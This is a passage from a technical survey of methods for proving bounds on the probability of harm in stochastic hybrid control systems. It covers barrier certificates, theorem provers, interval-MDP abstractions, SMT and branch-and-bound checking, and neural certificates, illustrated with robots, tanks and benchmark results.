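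Adding chance cannot make the general problem easier, since a model without chance is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. But the theorem only rules out an algorithm that answers correctly for every model. A program can still search for a certificate, report "safe" if a checker accepts one, and otherwise stop without a verdict after an hour. Its "safe" verdicts are all correct, but some safe models get no verdict. More computing time does not always help. Platzer notes that for some very simple classes of hybrid system, no procedure is guaranteed to eventually confirm every safe system or detect every unsafe one.

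Many researchers blame this difficulty on models that are more precise than any physical system. In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) therefore consider only claims that remain true after a sufficiently small disturbance. Their notation enforces this by allowing only strict inequalities, such as $x > 0$, in claims to be proved and only non-strict ones, such as $x \ge 0$, in assumptions. They prove that if a claim of this form says a system *can* reach a certain state, and the claim is true, then it has a proof that a systematic search will eventually find. Such a search would therefore find any robust route to harm, but a search for a proof of safety might never end. Xue's existence theorems for SDE certificates similarly require a strict margin between the true risk and the threshold.

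### Proofs about programs

Another way to verify a hybrid model is to write it as a program and reason about the program line by line. *Differential dynamic logic* does this with programs whose commands include differential equations. Suppose the greenhouse has no noise and no sensor failures, and the thermostat checks the temperature at least every half hour. The claim that it never exceeds 23 degrees is

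$$x \le 22 \;\to\; \big[\big(\,\text{if } x \ge 22 \text{ then } h := -0.5 \text{ else } h := 2;\;\; t := 0;\;\; \{x' = h,\; t' = 1 \;\&\; t \le 0.5\}\,\big)^{*}\big]\; x \le 23$$

The star means the program in parentheses repeats any number of times. The part in braces lets the temperature change at rate $h$ for at most half an hour. The square brackets mean that the statement after them holds at the end of every possible run.

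The proof needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that each repetition preserves. Here $x \le 23$ works. The rules of the logic split the proof into two cases and replace each differential equation by its solution. If the heater is on, the remaining step is to show that $x + 2t \le 23$ whenever $x < 22$ and $t \le 0.5$. A computer can decide this by ordinary arithmetic. For equations without a convenient solution, the user or the software must find another invariant for the motion itself.

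KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. Its developers enter it in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools for hybrid systems. In automatic mode, the prover receives only the model and the claim. In hinted mode it also receives some invariants, and in scripted mode a person has written much of the proof in advance. Mitsch, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, give these numbers of problems solved:

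| Problems | Total | Automatic | Hinted | Scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hybrid designs | 61 | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| Nonlinear continuous motion | 141 | 59 | 96 | 107 |
| Games against an opponent | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Case studies | 8 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The case studies concern train control, aircraft collision avoidance and robots that avoid obstacles. Successful proofs took only 7.5 seconds on average, even for the scripted case studies. Finding the proof is the harder part, especially for nonlinear motion, where the prover solved 59 problems without a script and 107 with one.

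A year later, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reported that automatic mode solved 85 of the same 141 nonlinear problems. Hinted mode's total fell from 96 to 56 only because the prover no longer switched to full automation when a user's own proof steps failed. Automatic mode still solved five of the eight case studies. In the same edition, another tool, HHLPy, proved that a controller keeps the water in a tank between two levels. People had to divide the motion into three modes and supply the invariants, and HHLPy then proved more than 690 proof obligations automatically.

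Language models may take over some of this human work. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) presents a system in which language models write proofs for KeYmaera X. The system works on five case studies without being tailored to any of them.

None of these results involves a probability. KeYmaera X handles nondeterministic jumps and inputs, so it can prove that harm never happens, but it cannot express the claim that the probability of harm is below one in ten thousand. Platzer's *stochastic differential dynamic logic* can express such claims. Its programs contain SDEs, random draws and choices with stated probabilities. The logic's main rule for SDEs is a form of the barrier bound with $c = 0$. If the model and the certificate are polynomials, a computer can decide the inequalities about the motion.

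Platzer illustrates the rule with a point that starts in the disk $x^2 + y^2 \le 1/3$, makes a jump that halves its $x$-coordinate, and then follows an SDE. With $x^2 + y^2$ as the certificate, the generator is 0, and the rule proves that the point reaches the circle $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ with probability at most 1/3. This bound is very loose, because the noise only moves the point around a circle and never further out, so the true probability is 0. Using the fourth power of the certificate lowers the bound to 1/81.

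This logic replaces nondeterministic choice with random choice, so it cannot directly express a risk bound that holds for every possible human decision. *Semantics and Axiomatization for Stochastic Differential Dynamic Logic* (2021) gives a version that allows both kinds of choice. *Extending Hybrid CSP with Probability and Stochasticity* (2015) develops a related logic for a language of communicating processes. The theorem-proving category of ARCH-COMP tests neither logic. StochasticBarrier.jl, a tool for stochastic barrier functions, took part in a different category in 2026, according to the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on models with piecewise constant dynamics.

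An ordinary prover can still handle part of the proof of a risk bound. Once the expected values after the jumps are worked out, the conditions on the greenhouse certificate are inequalities between ordinary functions and contain no probabilities. Probability is used again only in the theorem that turns these inequalities into a bound.

### Certificates for systems that act on contact

In the greenhouse, a rule fixed in advance decides what happens at each forced jump, whereas in Xia and Cosner's dribbled ball example, a controller chooses an action. Xia and Cosner developed certificates for systems like the ball. Earlier certificates for stochastic hybrid systems covered jumps that come at random times, follow a timer or happen when the controller chooses. According to Xia and Cosner, none could be used to prove that a system reaches its target before coming to harm when contact with a boundary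 forces the jumps and the outcome of each jump is random.

Their certificate extends the rule for SDEs that reach a target before harm. As in that rule, $V$ is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state and is at least some number $\beta > 1$ at every unsafe state. There must also be a rate $\varepsilon > 0$ such that

- $\mathcal{L}V \le -\varepsilon$ between contacts, and
- at each contact, some available action gives $\mathbb{E}[V(x^+)] \le V(x^-)$.

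Both conditions apply only at states outside the target where $V$ is below $\beta$. If the policy always picks an action that meets the contact condition, the system again has a probability of at least $1 - 1/\beta$ of reaching the target before any unsafe state. The expected time until it reaches either the target or a state where $V \ge \beta$ is at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$, where $x_0$ is the starting state.

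The proof follows the system from one contact to the next, so it must exclude Zeno behaviour, in which infinitely many contacts occur in a finite time. The false theorem about control barrier functions had a similar flaw, since its intervals could shrink to a single moment. Xia and Cosner assume that each jump leaves the system either at least a fixed distance from the boundary or moving away from it at a minimum speed. They also assume limits on the drift and the noise. From these assumptions they calculate a waiting time and a positive probability that the next contact takes at least that long, whatever happened before. This rules out Zeno behaviour.

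The candidate $V$ is a weighted sum of chosen functions, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $xy$. For a fixed policy, every condition is then linear in the weights, so a linear program can search for weights that satisfy the conditions at a finite grid of points. $V$ may still violate a condition between those points, so a separate program checks it by branch and bound, dividing the region into boxes until it can decide every condition in each box. Any violation it finds becomes a new constraint in the linear program.

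In Xia and Cosner's first demonstration, a space probe drifts through a field with three patches of debris and must reach the edge. If it leaves on the wrong side, a recovery system puts it back, but one recovery in ten drops it into the debris. The problem has only two dimensions, so they could compute the true probabilities numerically. The certified region, where the probe is proved to succeed with a probability of at least 0.8, covers 93.6 per cent of the region where the true probability is that high. The check used about 690,000 boxes for the motion and found two defects that the grid had missed. Without some functions that they had chosen to suit the debris patches, the generator met its negative limit at the grid points but rose to +19 between them.

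The second demonstration is a hopping robot that lands with too much energy and has to lose the excess over about 13 hops. Its damper fails on 0.3 per cent of landings. The linear program combined 45 polynomial terms, and the checker rejected the first candidate because $V$ was 0.005 too low at one unsafe state. The corrected certificate proves a success probability of at least 0.90. The robot succeeded in 99.97 per cent of 6,000 simulated runs, and the other two were undecided when the simulation ended. The theory also gives a very loose upper bound of 1,144 on the expected number of landings, compared with a simulated average of 13.8.

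In the third example, a robot dribbles a ball 16 metres past three obstacles. Xia and Cosner wrote this certificate by hand, and it gives a lower bound of 0.951 on the probability of success. They checked the motion with 580,000 boxes, but for the kicks they used numerical integration on a grid, with a correction for the space between grid points. The estimated integration error was below 0.00002, compared with a margin of 0.005.

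This demonstration also shows how a certificate can screen an arbitrary policy. The base policy aims straight at the target and ignores the obstacles. Before each kick, a filter computes the expected value of $V$ after the kick. In the general method, the filter permits the action if this value is no higher than the current $V$, and otherwise substitutes an action from a policy that meets the condition. The proof then covers any base policy, including an unanalysed neural network, as long as an acceptable action exists at every contact. For the ball, the filter also requires a minimum decrease in $V$ and enough room around the ball's path and resting point.

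Without the filter, the ball hit an obstacle in 68 of 200 episodes. With it, the ball reached the target in all 200, but the filter replaced 60 per cent of the kicks. Two hundred trials without a failure imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below 1.5 per cent, which is a tighter bound than the certificate's 4.9 per cent. But the test result applies only to this base policy and to starts like those in the trials, while the certificate covers every base policy and admissible start.

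## Replacing a continuous model by a finite one with a known error

A certificate for continuous motion is a formula that somebody has to find, and a poor choice can give a useless bound even when the robot is safe. Another method needs no such formula and instead replaces the continuous model with a finite one, called an *abstraction*. Software divides the state space into cells, bounds the probability of moving from each cell to each of the others, and runs the algorithms for finite models on the result.

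### Why the probabilities become intervals

Every day, half of the water in a storage tank drains away, and then rain adds between 0 and 1.25 metres, with every amount equally likely. Harm occurs if the level reaches 2 metres. We can divide the levels into three cells: Low (below 1 metre), High (from 1 to 2 metres) and Overflow.

The probability of going from High to Overflow in one day depends on the exact level. A tank at 1 metre drains to half a metre and cannot overflow, because that would take 1.5 metres of rain. A tank just below 2 metres drains to just below 1 metre and overflows with a probability of almost 0.2. The abstraction therefore stores an interval for the whole cell instead of a single probability.

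| From | To Low | To High | To Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 |
| High | 0 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.2 |

An *interval MDP* is an MDP with a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability instead of an exact value. The probabilities can take any values within these limits that add up to 1, and they may change from step to step. In general, each action has its own intervals, but the tank has only one action.

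*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) calls an abstraction *sound* if it meets two conditions. First, for every action and every point in a safe cell, the abstraction must allow the true probability distribution over next cells. Second, the cell for harm must contain the whole harmful region, so any partly harmful cell counts as harmful.

### The worst-case Bellman step

Value iteration works as before, except that each step also takes the worst allowed probabilities. With $\Gamma_{s,a}$ for the set of allowed distributions $\gamma$ and $x_k(s)$ for the bound on the risk within $k$ steps,

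$$x_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \max_{\gamma \in \Gamma_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} \gamma(s')\, x_k(s')$$

for every cell except Overflow, whose value is always 1. The inner maximum is easy to find. The algorithm gives each destination its lower limit, then hands out the remaining probability to the most dangerous destinations first. From High, the lower limits use up 0.6 and leave 0.4. Overflow receives 0.2 of this, High receives the other 0.2, and Low gets nothing.

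| Days | Bound from Low | Bound from High |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.264 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.488 |

These bounds can be proved sound by induction. Suppose the values in one row bound the risk at every point of each cell. The true probabilities from any point are among the allowed ones, so the average risk under them cannot exceed the worst allowed average, which is the value in the next row. To choose a policy, the software takes the minimum over actions instead of the maximum, and the controller uses the chosen action throughout the cell.

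The bounds can be loose. From Low, the true risk within two days is at most 0.01, but the table gives 0.12. After one day the level is below 1.75 metres, yet the calculation treats any tank in High as if it were nearly 2 metres full. Dividing High into equal cells lowers the two-day bound to 0.04 with two cells, 0.02 with four and 0.015 with eight.

### Tighter than intervals

For models with complicated motion, Gracia and Lahijanian also divide the noise into regions. For each region, they compute a set containing every state the system can reach from the cell with noise from that region. The upper limit on the probability of moving from the cell to a destination is the total probability of the noise regions whose sets overlap the destination. The lower limit includes only the regions whose sets lie entirely inside it.

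This loses information. In one of their examples, a fifth of the noise always takes the system into cell 5 or cell 6, but never certainly into one of them in particular. Both lower limits are therefore 0, and the interval MDP allows the system to avoid both cells, which the real system cannot do. They propose a *set-valued MDP*, which keeps the probability of each noise region and assumes only that the system lands in the worst cell that this noise can reach:

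$$x_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{c} P(c)\, \max_{s' \in q(s,a,c)} x_k(s')$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability of noise region $c$, and $q(s,a,c)$ is the set of cells that noise in $c$ can lead to. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that this bound is never looser than the one from intervals on the same cells and noise regions. On a model of a steered vehicle with 27,001 cells and 37 noise regions, the interval version certified an average probability of 0.048 of reaching the target safely, and the set-valued version certified 0.411. The simulated success rates were about 0.87 and 0.91, respectively.

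Ordinary intervals can fail even in one dimension. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool that estimates the intervals from data. It reports that, for a temperature model with about 1,000 cells, ordinary intervals gave a certified success probability of 0. Adding limits for groups of neighbouring cells raised the certified probability to 0.738.

### The basic error estimate

Older tools build an ordinary Markov chain and calculate the error separately. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014), in *FAUST²*, describe one that picks a point in each cell and treats every state in the cell as if it were there. The error depends on how fast the transition density $t(y \mid x)$, the density of the next state $y$ given the present state $x$, changes with $x$. Suppose that for some constant $h$, the steepness,

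$$|t(y \mid x) - t(y \mid z)| \le h\,|x - z| \quad \text{for all } x, y, z$$

If the cells have width $\delta$, replacing $x$ by the chosen point changes the density by at most $h\delta$ at each $y$. Over a state space of volume $L$, this changes the probability of any event at the next step by at most $h\delta L$. Errors from the rest of the run carry over, but the chain only averages them over the next states, which cannot make them larger. Each step therefore adds at most $h\delta L$, and after $N$ steps

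$$|\text{true risk} - \text{computed risk}| \le N h \delta L$$

For 100 steps, a steepness of 1 and a target error of $10^{-4}$ on a unit interval, the cells must have width $10^{-4}/100 = 10^{-6}$, so there are $10^6$ of them. If every cell can lead to every other, the table has $10^{12}$ probabilities and takes up 8 terabytes. A unit square has $10^{12}$ cells of the same width, so storing just one value per cell already takes 8 terabytes.

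A steepness of 1 is also optimistic. If a step adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the state, the steepness is about $0.24/\sigma^2$, or 24 for $\sigma = 0.1$. Lavaei and colleagues point out that the error bound grows without limit as the noise approaches zero, so systems with less noise need finer grids. The tank has no finite steepness because the probability density of its rainfall jumps from 0 to a positive value, but the interval method still handles it easily.

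An *adaptive grid* uses small cells only where they are needed. FAUST² can measure the steepness separately for each pair of cells, start with a coarse grid, and keep splitting the cells with the largest errors until the total error is small enough. Suppose the steepness in the example above is 1 for starting states in one hundredth of the interval and 0.01 everywhere else. The steep part then needs 10,000 cells and the rest needs 9,900, for a total of about 20,000 instead of a million.

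### Motion between samples

Most abstraction tools assume that time moves in steps, so they can miss harm that occurs between two samples of a continuous motion.

A safety margin can cover the robot's motion between samples. The corridor robot hits a wall when it is 0.5 metres from the centre line. If we sample its position every 0.01 seconds, the noise within one step has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. We therefore count any sampled position more than 0.44 metres from the centre line as harmful. A robot within this limit at one sample must move at least 6 centimetres, or six standard deviations, to hit a wall before the next. By the reflection principle, the probability of this is below 4 in a billion per step, or less than 4 in a million over the 1,000 steps of a 10-second trip. Adding this to the probability that any sampled position exceeds 0.44 metres gives a sound bound on the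 probability that the robot hits a wall at any time during the trip.

Short steps make the basic error estimate much worse because there are more steps and each has less noise. The steepness is now about 2,400, and an error of $10^{-4}$ requires about 19 billion cells.

Interval bounds need far fewer cells than the basic estimate, which adds the largest possible error at every step, even when the robot is near the centre and a small displacement hardly changes its risk. For this robot, the worst case is roughly that it always stands at the outer edge of its cell. With cells 0.1 millimetres wide and 100 steps a second, this acts like an outward push of at most 1 centimetre per second. Near the limit, the steering pulls the robot back at 44 centimetres per second. About 9,000 cells should therefore be enough to prove that the risk is below one in ten thousand.

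*Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) deals with the related problem of how far apart paths that start in the same cell can get. For a quadcopter, it calculates a radius $r$ such that, under the same noise, a path from anywhere in the cell stays within $r$ of the path from the centre throughout the time step. If the central path avoids every obstacle enlarged by $r$, all paths from the cell avoid the actual obstacles. But the method allows the cell-to-cell probabilities to come from simulation, in which case the result is a statistical estimate rather than a sound bound.

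### The scale that tools reach

ARCH-COMP also has a category for stochastic models. Its latest results are from 2025, since EasyChair's list of the following year's papers, *ARCH26* (2026), has no report for this category. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report: Stochastic Models* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives these results for IntervalMDP.jl, a tool based on interval MDPs, on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. The last column is the difference between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success, averaged over the cells.

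| Model | Dimensions | Cells | Total time | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot with an obstacle | 2 | 1,681 | 20 seconds | 0.0002 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2,500 | 21 seconds | 0.64 |
| Automated anaesthesia | 3 | 4,800 | 1 second | 0.66 |
| Building temperature | 4 | 1,225 | 0.2 seconds | 0.25 |
| Building temperature | 7 | 4.9 million | 2.2 hours | over 0.9999 |
| Autonomous vehicle | 7 | 157,500 | 31 hours | lower bound is 0 |

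The patrol robot's result is precise even though the basic error estimate gives no bound for an unlimited horizon like this robot's. One likely reason is that the robot can cross half of its area in a single step, so it can correct most disturbances.

Both seven-dimensional results are useless. The building model's 4.9 million cells provide only 8 divisions along most axes, and 100 along each would require $10^{14}$ cells. For the vehicle, no cell fitted entirely inside the target, so the software could never verify that the vehicle had arrived. Even for a simplified three-dimensional vehicle model with 7,938 cells, another tool, IMPaCT, took about 52 minutes and more than 7 GB of memory to calculate the intervals.

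Some high-dimensional models are easier to handle because of their structure. SySCoRe, a third tool, reduced a seven-dimensional building model to two dimensions because the requirement concerned only one zone's temperature. Using 9 million cells, it took 71 seconds to certify a probability of up to 0.973 that this temperature stays within half a degree of its target for six steps. Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues warn that the tools' versions of this model differ, so the comparison with the failed attempt is only approximate.

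Another useful structure is noise that acts independently on each coordinate, which lets the software store separate intervals for each coordinate. In four dimensions with 50 cells per axis, each cell and action then needs at most 200 intervals instead of 6.25 million. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) used up to 23 times less memory this way on models with up to four dimensions, and certified success probabilities up to 25 percentage points higher. It estimates the intervals from data, so its bounds hold with a stated confidence.

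Grids also work when the world model is a trained neural network. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) bound the network's output over each cell and work backwards from the target, one step at a time. On a difficult navigation task, policies they built to be easy to certify had guaranteed success probabilities eight to nine times higher than those from ordinary reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that the method does not yet scale to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning environments.

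### Grid or barrier function

In two or three dimensions, a grid often gives a tighter bound than a barrier function, which Gracia and Lahijanian describe as more conservative and often limited to a bounded horizon. A grid gives every cell its own bound, and a user with more computing time can shrink the gap without finding a better formula. In Gracia and Lahijanian's two-dimensional vehicle model, going from 901 to 5,626 cells reduced the average gap for intervals from 0.156 to 0.048 and increased the computing time from under a minute to about 19 minutes.

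The anaesthesia model shows how the two kinds of result differ. PRoTECT, a tool for barrier functions, took 1.9 seconds to prove that a patient who receives no drug stays in the safe region with a probability of at least 0.95 from every starting state in one box. IntervalMDP.jl took about a second for the same safe region, but with a choice of three doses. It computed a separate lower bound for each cell, and these averaged 0.34, with a maximum of 0.9998.

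In higher dimensions, barrier functions work better than grids unless the model has a structure that the grid can exploit. A grid for the building with 20 rooms would need $10^{20}$ cells, while a quadratic barrier function has 231 coefficients. A quadratic function may still be too simple to prove the required bound, as $x^2$ was for the corridor robot.

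## Checking an inequality at every point of a region

A barrier function with a few hundred coefficients avoids a huge grid, but we still have to prove that it satisfies its inequalities at every point of the region. Calculus was enough for the corridor robot, because the generator of $e^{50x^2}$ is a short formula whose maximum is easy to find. But if $V$ or the policy is a neural network, the formula has thousands of terms. Testing many points does not prove the inequalities either. Xia and Cosner's first candidate for the space probe satisfied them at every grid point but failed between grid points.

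We can compare the methods of proof using just the claim that $x - x^2 \le c$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1. The maximum of $x - x^2$ on this interval is 0.25, at $x = 0.5$, so the claim is true whenever $c$ is at least 0.25.

### Sums of squares

For $c = 0.25$ there is a one-line proof:

$$0.25 - (x - x^2) = (x - 0.5)^2 \ge 0$$

Sum-of-squares programming searches for such identities automatically. It can also use the inequalities that define the region. For example, $x - x^2 \ge 0$ holds exactly when $x$ is between 0 and 1, so the identity $x = x^2 + (x - x^2)$ proves that $x$ is not negative there. The output is a list of squares, and a checker only has to multiply them out and compare coefficients.

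The search is over the entries of a matrix with one row for each product of variables whose degree is at most half the polynomial's. With twelve variables, the matrix has 91 rows for degree 4 and 125,970 for degree 16, so the method handles many dimensions only if the degree is low. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, add that the user must choose the polynomial's building blocks carefully. They mention a benchmark with only two variables for which earlier researchers reported no such barrier function below degree 6.

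Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, so a failed search does not show that the inequality is violated. The solvers use floating-point numbers, so the squares usually match the polynomial only approximately, and software has to correct the identity before it counts as a proof.

### SMT solvers

A solver for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) takes a logical formula about numbers and looks for values that make it true. To prove an inequality, we ask the solver for a violation, such as an $x$ between 0 and 1 with $x - x^2 > 0.25$. An answer of "unsatisfiable" means that no violation exists, which proves the inequality. If the answer is "satisfiable", the solver also returns a point where the inequality fails.

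The solver Z3 can in principle decide any such question about polynomials. It can also handle networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, because each unit is linear in each of these two cases. But 50 units have up to $2^{50}$ combinations of cases, and the formula for the expected next value of $V$ adds more.

In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026) used Z3 to check neural certificates with one to four neurons for 17 small programs with random choices. In one program, a robot on a line starts at 10 and at each step moves forward by 1 or back by 2, with equal probability. It is safe once it is below 0, and harm occurs above 100. A certificate with three neurons took about ten seconds to train and check and gave an average bound of 0.027, compared with 0.099 for the best linear certificate.

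Both bounds are extremely loose. Let $\varphi \approx 1.618$ be the golden ratio. The average of $\varphi$ and $\varphi^{-2}$ is 1, so the expected value of $\varphi^x$ stays constant, and Ville's inequality gives a bound of $\varphi^{-91}$, or about $10^{-19}$. Three ReLU neurons produce a function with only a few straight pieces, which cannot match exponential growth.

Z3's guarantee does not extend to sines, exponentials or the smooth activation functions that many networks use. No algorithm can decide every question about such formulas. The solver dReal therefore has a weaker second answer, "δ-satisfiable", which means that a solution exists if we loosen each inequality by a small amount δ. Suppose δ is 0.001 and we again ask for $x - x^2 > 0.25$. No point satisfies this inequality, but $x = 0.5$ satisfies the loosened version because 0.25 is more than 0.249, so dReal may return "δ-satisfiable".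 That answer doesn't tell us whether the original inequality has a solution. The user can evaluate the formula at the returned point, choose a smaller δ, or prove a slightly weaker bound, such as $x - x^2 \le 0.26$, since dReal must return "unsatisfiable" for $x - x^2 > 0.26$.

### Intervals, straight lines and splitting

*Interval arithmetic* computes with ranges instead of numbers. If $x$ is in $[0,1]$, so is $x^2$, and subtracting one range from the other gives

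$$[0,1] - [0,1] = [-1,1]$$

The true range is $[0, 0.25]$. The result is sound but far too wide, because the calculation treats the $x$ in each term as a separate variable and so allows $x = 1$ in one and $x = 0$ in the other. Splitting the interval into smaller pieces reduces the error. On a piece $[a,b]$ the result is $[a - b^2,\ b - a^2]$. Ten equal pieces together give $[-0.1, 0.35]$, and a hundred give $[-0.01, 0.26]$.

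*Linear bound propagation* preserves the dependence on $x$ by enclosing each curve between two straight lines. On $[0,1]$, $x^2$ lies between $x - 0.25$ and $x$, so $x - x^2$ lies between 0 and 0.25. This is its exact range, found without splitting the interval. For a neural network, software encloses each activation function between two lines and carries them through the layers. The resulting bounds are rarely exact, because every bend in a curve leaves a gap between the lines, but they are usually much tighter than those from interval arithmetic.

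*Branch and bound* combines either method with selective splitting. It computes bounds on a piece, and if they prove the inequality, that piece needs no further splitting. If they prove a violation, the whole certificate fails. Otherwise, it divides the piece and tries again. To prove $x - x^2 \le 0.251$ with intervals, a uniform grid needs 1,000 pieces, while repeatedly halving only the undecided pieces needs 124, most of them near $x = 0.5$. The output is a list of pieces that a checker can confirm separately.

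With intervals, this procedure never proves the claim for $c = 0.25$, because the upper bound on a piece next to 0.5 is slightly more than 0.25 however small the piece is. Branch and bound generally needs a margin, and it needs more pieces as the margin shrinks.

Vertovec and colleagues used linear bounds and branch and bound to check neural barrier functions for models without noise. They divided the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts and split undecided ones along the longest edge. Their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on two problems that took dReal about 11 and 30 minutes. On two others, dReal ran out of time. Their method checked one of these, which had a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, in 145 seconds. The hardest of their six problems needed about three million regions and 36 minutes on an old graphics card.

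### How the cost grows with dimension

Splitting each dimension into ten pieces gives 100 cells in two dimensions and $10^{12}$ in twelve. At about 1,400 regions per second, the speed measured on that hardest problem, checking $10^{12}$ cells would take over 22 years. The cells can be checked independently, so a thousand graphics cards could finish in about eight days, but with 20 pieces per dimension they would need almost a century.

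Selective splitting reduces the number of cells without removing the exponential growth. Kong and colleagues measured this on a model that they could extend to any number of dimensions. The policy pulls every coordinate towards zero, and the noise in each coordinate is proportional to its size. In each case they certified a probability of at least 0.95 of reaching the target before the unsafe set:

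| Dimensions | Units in the certificate's hidden layers | Cells | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 and 64 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 64 and 64 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 64 and 16 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 64 and 16 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

Each extra dimension multiplied the number of cells by between 5 and 13, even though the larger models had smaller networks.

In ten dimensions, the guarantee is only statistical. After a million samples and 94 seconds of computing, the inequalities could still fail on up to 0.013 per cent of the states, weighted by the sampling distribution. In a ten-dimensional cube, 0.013 per cent of the volume is enough for a smaller cube with sides 41 per cent as long, and a system could easily pass through a gap of that size.

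### The extra work that chance creates

Without noise, each state has one successor, so the check only compares two values of $V$. With noise, it must bound the average of $V$ over all possible successors. If $V$ is a neural network, this average usually has no usable formula.

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) handle models that move in steps by dividing the noise into cells, as Gracia and Lahijanian do for their grids, and averaging an upper bound on $V$ over these cells. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be anywhere between $-1$ and 1, and $V(x) = x^2$. The true average of $V$ is 1/3. With two noise cells the bound is 1, because $V$ reaches 1 in both, and with twenty it is 0.385. The check has to repeat this calculation for every cell of the state space, so dividing each of three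 state variables and three noise variables into ten pieces requires a million evaluations of the bound.

A stricter safety threshold also makes the check harder. To prove a success probability of 0.999999, $V$ must rise from at most 1 at the start to at least a million at the unsafe states. If these are one unit apart, the slope of $V$ has to average about a million somewhere along the way, and a grid must be very fine to say anything about the points between its nodes. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. The condition on the noise becomes

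$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(x_{t+1})}\big] < V(x_t)$$

This is stricter than requiring the expected value of $V$ to decrease, but the gentler slope outweighs the added strictness. They report consistently certifying probabilities as high as 0.999999, which leaves at most a one-in-a-million chance of harm, well below the threshold of one in ten thousand. The exponential certificates for the corridor robot also have simple logarithms, since the logarithm of $e^{50x^2}$ is $50x^2$.

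For an SDE, the check doesn't have to divide the noise into cells, but it must also bound the derivatives of $V$ in the generator. The network has to be smooth, which excludes ReLU units because they have kinks. By the chain rule, each derivative is a sum of products of terms from different layers, and bounds on products are looser than bounds on the terms. Neustroev and colleagues found that their bounds on the generator were much looser than those on $V$, so their program often had to split cells for this condition alone.

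### Training, checking and retraining

Most neural certificates come from a loop between a learner and a verifier. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes it as guessing a solution, checking it and using any failure to improve the next guess. The steps are:

1. The learner draws sample states and trains $V$ to reduce a penalty, which adds up the amounts by which $V$ violates the inequalities at those states.
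2. The verifier searches the whole region for violations, using an SMT solver or branch and bound.
3. If it proves that there are none, the loop ends with a valid certificate.
4. Otherwise, the learner adds the violating states to its samples and trains again.

Only the verifier has to be sound, so the learner can estimate the average over noise from a few random draws. But the loop is not guaranteed to end. If it runs out of time, the user often cannot tell whether the policy is unsafe, the network is too small or the bounds are too loose.

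The learner can also adjust the policy. Žikelić and colleagues deliberately stopped training three policies early, then looked for certificates. With the policies fixed, the loop failed on all three tasks. When it could also change the policy, it certified success probabilities of 0.967 and 0.809 on two tasks and failed on the third, an inverted pendulum that a motor has to swing up and balance. With better initial policies, it certified probabilities between 0.904 and 0.933 on all three tasks, with a limit of three hours each. The policies and certificates had two hidden layers of 128 units.

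Kong and colleagues combine the learner and the verifier. Their penalty uses the proved bounds on each cell instead of values at sample points, so a penalty of zero proves the inequality. Training then favours networks that are easy to bound as well as correct. The program regularly splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the inequality by a wide margin.

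### Certified results for continuous time

Neustroev and colleagues tested their method on two models with two dimensions each. One was an inverted pendulum whose policy had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the certificate had two layers of 32. They started with 160,000 cells, and each check took about 15 seconds on a laptop. After three or four checks on average, the loop certified a probability of at least 0.9 for reaching the target safely and another of at least 0.9 for staying there.

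The second number is doubtful because the pendulum, like the corridor robot, has no resting point where the noise vanishes. The noise will eventually push it out of any bounded target, so no positive lower bound on the probability of staying there forever can be right. The first number does not depend on such a resting point.

Kong and colleagues repeated both tests for the reaching part alone, with a threshold of 0.95. On the two-dimensional version of their own test model, the older method needed 92,911 cells and 54 seconds, while theirs needed 607 cells and 14 seconds. On the pendulum, their method used a fifth as many cells as the older one but took 7 minutes instead of 2. In three dimensions, the older method ran out of memory on a computer with 128 GB.

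All these probabilities are modest. A proof that a policy succeeds with probability at least 0.95 allows it to fail once in 20 attempts, 500 times the threshold of one in ten thousand. When Kong and colleagues trained policies together with certificates, every simulated run succeeded, but the certificates guaranteed a success probability of only 0.95.

### What keeps large policies out of reach

The largest policies in these experiments have about 17,000 weights, while a large language model has many billions. The number of inputs is a bigger obstacle than the number of weights, since a larger network just takes more computation per cell, while each added input multiplies the number of cells. A policy that steers by a camera with 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and splitting each input into even two pieces would give about $10^{3010}$ cells. The world model would also have to describe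 how every pixel responds to the robot's actions.

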